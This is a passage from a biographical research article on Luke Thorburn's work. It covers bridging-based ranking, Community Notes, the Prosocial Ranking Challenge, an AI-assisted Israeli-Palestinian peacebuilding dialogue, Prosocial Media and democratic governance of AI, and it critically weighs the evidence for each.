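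Finally, someone could use a system that identifies bridging posts to promote divisive ones, just by changing a sign in its value model. The paper offers no technical fix for this and says that development may be worthwhile only if the risk of misuse is low enough. Its general reply to objections is that engagement-based ranking already affects conflict and gets far less scrutiny. This is a good reason to test bridging, but it doesn't show that bridging would do better.

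### What Community Notes has shown

Most studies of Community Notes test whether it limits misinformation. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Twitter's paper on the algorithm, Wojcik and colleagues reported a study conducted on the platform. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that displaying a note reduced reposts by up to 34%.

Later results conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by Chuai and colleagues. The first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and the second found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay is one possible reason for weak effects, because a note can't stop reposts made before it appears. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, notes appeared slowly, and X began a pilot of a new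 scoring method in November 2025 in response to such criticism.

These figures provide little evidence about understanding or trust. Discouragingly, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that displaying a note led users to post angrier and more disgusted replies to the misleading post, so a note that both sides approve of can still lead readers to attack the person it corrects.

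In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) examined how contributors rated notes around March 2022, when Twitter replaced majority rule with the bridging algorithm, and concluded that the change reduced polarization. But Twitter announced the algorithm together with an expansion of the programme, which makes the algorithm's effect harder to isolate. Twitter also told contributors about the new rule in a banner, so some may have rated differently because they knew that one-sided support no longer counted. That would be an example of the incentives Ovadya had in mind, though it concerns the volunteers who rate notes rather than the much larger public that reads them.

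Other platforms have adopted the approach. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, Meta publishes a note only when people who disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Neither Meta nor X automatically reduces the reach of a post that has a note. In an October 2023 article for Nieman Lab, Thorburn and Ovadya wrote that Facebook and X had both used the logic of bridging-based ranking, but not in their main feeds.

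### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

An experiment led by Stray put bridging signals into main feeds. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 US adults saw on Facebook, X and Reddit on their computers. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

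Three of the five algorithms used bridging signals. Two reordered posts and comments using classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded the study. The classifiers are designed to detect qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two algorithms also ranked insults and outrage lower. Thorburn and five others built the third, Diverse Approval, and his name is listed first.

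Challenging Stereotypes promoted posts such as one by a Democrat rejecting a typically liberal position. It drew on the related idea that people listen when someone from their own side surprises them. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

| Algorithm | Change in affective polarization (standard deviations) | Change in time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
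| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | +0.48 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.51 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36 |
| Add News | −0.044 | +0.19 |

Taken together, the algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Stray says the experiment shows that reducing polarization is possible, which is reasonable, but the effect is small and the evidence for it is not strong. The average gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party was about 40 points, and it narrowed by about 1.5, a change that is significant only at the 10% level. The effect on the combined index, which also covers having friends in each party, is significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.02), but it would not be after a strict correction for the study's ten primary outcomes.

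General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party, wellbeing and news knowledge did not change significantly, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The effect on engagement varied by platform. Across all five algorithms, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So a platform's own ranking doesn't always maximize the time people spend there, and bridging doesn't necessarily reduce it. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced use by about a sixth.

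Diverse Approval applied the rule from the example of posts A and B. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. A post passed if it scored at least 3 for both, and the lower score determined its priority. The algorithm replaced political and social posts with ones that passed, which kept cat videos from dominating the feed.

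Diverse Approval's estimated effect on polarization was the smallest of the five and not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.046 standard deviations to an increase of 0.024, so it could still work as well as the best algorithms in the trial. It also started about a month later than the two Jigsaw algorithms. The team never systematically checked the language model's scores, so the trial tested the model's predictions of cross-party approval, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from real people.

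Add News had the largest estimated effect, though chance could explain its lead over Diverse Approval. It used no bridging signal and came closest to exposure diversity, the motif that Ovadya and Thorburn doubted. However, they warned about showing people the other side's posts indiscriminately, whereas Add News chose reliable outlets, gave half the weight to those in the political centre, and matched stories to each user's interests.

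The trial could not test Ovadya's original argument about incentives, because politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people with a browser extension. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking and writers adapted. Writers might also learn to produce posts that score well without building any trust, a risk Ovadya and Thorburn call "bridging-bait".

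## Peacebuilding and democratic AI governance since 2024

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Thorburn and six co-authors used bridging-based ranking outside a social media feed, to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did it. In a social media post announcing the paper on 4 March 2025, Thorburn pointed to the "Habermas Machine", an AI pipeline that had found common ground between ideologically diverse groups in laboratory settings, and asked whether this kind of approach could help in real conflicts.

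The team worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), which connects peacebuilding groups in the region. Relations between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders were tense in early 2024, and many doubted that a joint dialogue would achieve anything. The team therefore began with separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either of the other groups. The first group would have to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organisers asked Israeli Jews to go first because of the imbalance of power. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues and about 120 in the joint dialogue that followed.

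### From raw answers to joint statements

Each of the four dialogues had the same steps:

1. Participants anonymously answered open questions on Remesh, an online platform, and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could read them all, so an algorithm estimated the missing votes.
2. Bridging-based ranking picked out the answers most likely to have support on every side.
3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series extracted the distinct ideas from these answers and wrote a clear version of each, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Local language experts checked the results against the originals, and a group with members from all sides decided which statements were fair.
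4. Participants voted on every final statement. This time the team counted only votes that people had actually cast.

Two methods supplied the answers in step 2. The first was max-min agreement, which scores an answer by its approval in the group that likes it least. This becomes fragile when the groups also include divisions by age, gender and religiosity, because a single low estimate, which may be wrong, can give a low score to an answer that bridges the main divide.

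The team therefore also used the Community Notes model, which gives each answer an approval term and a slant. They kept answers close to a target with an approval term of 2 and no slant. For example, an answer with an approval term of 1.0 and a slant of 0.9 is √(1.0² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.35 from the target. An answer with a lower approval term of 0.8 but no slant is 1.2 away, so it ranks higher. An answer needed to pass only one of the two methods.

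Language affected trust as well as comprehension. In blind comparisons of the language model's output, native speakers always preferred the versions produced with instructions and examples in their own language. The joint dialogue ran in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. Google Translate translated participants' answers live, with no human check, so some people may have voted on statements that differed slightly from what their writers intended.

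The team reported that the language model cut the drafting stage, which can take months of negotiation, to a few hours. This made it practical to run several dialogues within a few months.

### What the peacebuilders agreed on

Participants in the separate dialogues were asked about their values, their hopes for the future and their red lines, for themselves and for the other side. Some of these red lines matched. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not themselves talk of deporting Palestinians.

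Another red line, for Israeli Jews, was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. Some of the Israelis and Palestinians reviewing the results feared that this would rule out discussing why the attack happened. They agreed that the red line applied only to justifying the attack, which meant claiming that it was morally right, and not to explaining its causes.

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region.

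| Statement | Addressed to | Agreement in the least supportive group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| International fund to prepare for a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | World leaders | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
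| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% |
| Recognize both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

Participants also ranked the statements, which the team scored using the Dowdall method. A statement got one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third for each third and so on. The team averaged the points within each group and then across the three groups, so that each group counted equally. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88 and the next highest demand 0.33. Anyone who didn't put the ceasefire first could give it at most half a point, so on average at least three-quarters of each group must have put it first. Instant-runoff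 voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places, gave the same winner. ALLMEP received the five demands as a joint letter to use in its advocacy.

These levels of agreement are high partly because of how the team chose the statements. Only ideas that already seemed to have support on every side reached the final vote, and the team published only a selection of the results. The participants were also people who worked for peace and had volunteered for the project. Konya and colleagues warn that the participants' views do not represent those of Israelis and Palestinians in general. The published results do not give the size of each group in the final vote; in a group of 25, for example, 84% would be 21 people.

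The project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the ranking and the language model did better than a good human facilitator would have. Konya works for Remesh and another author works for ALLMEP. The authors call the paper a case study, not research. The project does show that the method can work in wartime with people willing to take part.

People also agree more readily with vague statements than with specific ones. A government can recognize trauma without changing any policy. Ending settlement expansion would require a definite change, and the statement that included it had the lowest agreement. Konya and colleagues want to develop an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is and use it alongside the bridging score. They also suggest a much harder test, putting the final vote to representative samples of the public by telephone and in person.

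### Good conflict and bad conflict

Bridging is meant to make room for productive conflict, so its designers need some idea of which conflicts are productive. Thorburn has worked with Stray, Julie Hawke and Emillie de Keulenaar to collect the ways people distinguish good conflict from bad. In a post on 31 January 2025, he invited people to a workshop near Chicago to help with the collection and co-author a paper.

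The same event can be good conflict under one of these distinctions and bad conflict under another. For example, a peaceful strike that wins higher pay but leaves staff and managers distrusting each other is good conflict if the test is non-violence, but bad if the test is trust. A feed that ranked posts about the strike would have to favour one test over the other.

The project does not seem to have produced a paper yet. Stray's list of publications, which runs to April 2026, doesn't include one, though it does include a research agenda for AI that helps de-escalate conflict.

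### *Prosocial Media*

De Keulenaar also worked with Thorburn on a proposal for a new kind of platform, along with co-authors including the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) argues that feeds use data about people's communities but hide it from them. Someone who sees a popular post can't tell whether the whole country agrees with it or only people like themselves.

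Their remedy depends on common knowledge, which the philosopher David Lewis described and the game theorist Robert Aumann formalized. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, if every household on a street wants to close the street to cars, nothing may happen until they learn that the others want it too.

Every post would carry at least one label about a community the user belongs to. A label might read "Americans agree on" for a widely accepted post or "Americans are debating" for a disputed one. Clicking the second label would open the leading posts on each side, perhaps with a language model's summary of the arguments. A Republican might see that a post is widely accepted among Republicans but disputed among Americans as a whole. To produce these labels, the platform would need to collect disapproval as well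 as approval, for example with a thumbs-down button.

The ranking would favour posts that bridge a community's main subgroups, and it would match divisive posts with posts from the other side. Weyl and colleagues base this on the assumption that disagreement weakens a community's common belief. For example, every member of one community might believe a claim to degree 0.5, while half the members of another believe it to degree 0.9 and the other half to degree 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both, but the formal model gives the divided community a common belief below 0.5. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that this model is incomplete.

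The business model would change too. Individuals and communities could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value, including posts that bridge their own divisions. An employer on LinkedIn, for example, might pay to promote posts that help its departments understand each other. Advertisers could target a community with its consent, in return for money or extra weight in the ranking. The platform and content creators would share the income, and the platform would subsidize new or underserved communities until they could pay.

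The payments are the most doubtful part. If communities can buy weight, wealthy ones will have more influence over what their members see. The subsidies give a platform little reason to support a group that will never be able to pay. An employer that pays for cohesion may also not want its staff to see posts about forming a union.

The labels show whether people accept a claim, not whether it is accurate, so a false rumour that a whole town believes would carry a label of agreement, which might make it more convincing. The platform would also have to work out which communities people belong to, and some people would rather keep their religion or sexuality private. Labels that name political parties could make party identity more prominent, although Weyl and colleagues hope to counter this by helping people form groups that cut across existing divides, such as local gymnasts who want better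 facilities.

The proposal is still a design. The labels would be easier to test than the payments because researchers could add them to existing feeds with a browser extension and see whether users got better at judging what other people think.

### Who decides how an AI behaves

Companies also make most of the rules for AI systems. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) describes how a company could hand over these decisions in stages. The paper draws on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which control passes gradually from the driver to the car. Thorburn is the third of its fourteen authors, and it later appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

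They mostly mean processes like citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group, usually chosen by lot, learns about an issue and deliberates before deciding. Their running example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI. An assembly might, for example, want to stop a company's chatbot from using personal details to tailor political arguments to each user.

| Level | What passes to the democratic process | What happens to the ban |
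|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes its own rules and need not ask anyone |
| L1 | Informing the decision | The assembly recommends a ban, and the company decides what to make of it |
| L2 | Specifying the decision | The assembly writes the rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Making the decision | The rule binds the company unless a procedure set in advance finds it infeasible |
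| L4 | Starting the process | An assembly with binding powers meets automatically, for example before each new model is deployed |
| L5 | Deciding how decisions are made | Democratic bodies also control when assemblies meet and how they work, under checks and balances |

L4 closes a loophole in L3, where a company could avoid an unwelcome rule by never calling an assembly.

Most real-world efforts are at L1. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. It removed duplicates, adapted the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the principles. They also put Meta's Community Forums on AI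 at L1.

The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts reach L4, but the Board was never meant to represent the public. A high level doesn't make a decision democratic, so the framework also assesses thirteen qualities of a process, including whether its participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can legally bind itself and whether the public knows about the process. If these are poor, moving up a level may only commit the company to a bad decision. Two authors worked at Meta's AI lab, so the assessment of Meta is not fully independent.

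A company could also reach L4 on its chatbot's tone while keeping decisions about releasing dangerous models at L0. The framework doesn't prescribe which decisions to share, but it describes the case for sharing as strongest when a decision affects outsiders, people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost.

Ovadya and colleagues respond to the objection that governments should simply regulate by arguing that companies know more about their systems, can act faster and often operate beyond any one government's reach. They also want regulators to use democratic processes. But when a rule becomes expensive, a company may find a way to avoid it, which is harder if the rule is a law than if the company adopted it voluntarily.

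Others worry that assemblies would slow AI development and perhaps give undemocratic countries an advantage. The paper argues that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones. The peacebuilding project offers some support, since each dialogue took only a few weeks. However, its participants wrote short appeals, and rules that engineers must implement would need much more detail.

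Thorburn has also advised Meta on the collective alignment of AI systems, according to his undated biography at the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Collective alignment means using the judgements of many people to shape how an AI behaves. The biography doesn't describe the advice or what Meta did with it.

### Views on AI risk

The democracy levels paper is also the fullest statement on AI risk that Thorburn has co-written. In it, Ovadya and colleagues warn that AI could concentrate power, put dangerous capabilities in the hands of malicious people or gradually leave most people with little influence. They think democratic control will probably be necessary for a good future, though not sufficient. They also suggest that it could ease races between rival developers, for example by helping a developer show that its intentions are benign. This is plausible, but they give no example of it happening.

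An earlier piece, *Views on AI Aren't Binary* by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, rejects the idea that opinion on these risks divides into two camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced AI systems. Some researchers who also worked on the dangers of AI objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and neglected other harms.

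This resembles Thorburn's concern about societal sorting. A person can worry both about losing control of future systems and about biased hiring software today. If people come to treat one worry as a sign that someone dismisses the other, two compatible opinions start to mark people as belonging to opposing sides. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* is probably another version of the extended abstract *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, but Thorburn's authorship is confirmed only for the abstract.

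In March 2025, Thorburn and thirteen coauthors also posted *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer et al., 2025). The agenda starts from the view that guiding the development of AI becomes more important as its capabilities grow. A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a medical chatbot that passes every laboratory test may still do harm if a hospital gives its staff no time to check the answers. Another coauthor, Victoria Krakovna, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Because the agenda has so many authors, it is better evidence of what they agree on than of Thorburn's personal priorities.

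### Position in late 2026

An undated Knight First Amendment Institute biography describes Thorburn as a doctoral student working on social media, AI governance and peace processes, and as a research fellow at the AI & Democracy Foundation, which maintains the democracy levels framework. The 2025 version of the democracy levels paper lists both the foundation and King's as his affiliations.

Build Up, a peacebuilding organisation, lists Thorburn as a researcher on an undated page. The page describes his work on recommenders that reduce the risk of conflict and mentions affiliations with a research network at Harvard and a laboratory at the Australian National University. In a post on 30 June 2025, he announced a workshop on technology policy he was co-organizing and complained that such policy often takes a linear, top-down view of complex systems.

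It is unclear whether he has finished his doctorate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's biography describes him as a final-year student, and a copy of his social media profile with posts up to 30 October 2025 calls him a PhD candidate. No thesis or new job had been found by December 2026. He began the programme in 2021, so these descriptions may be out of date.
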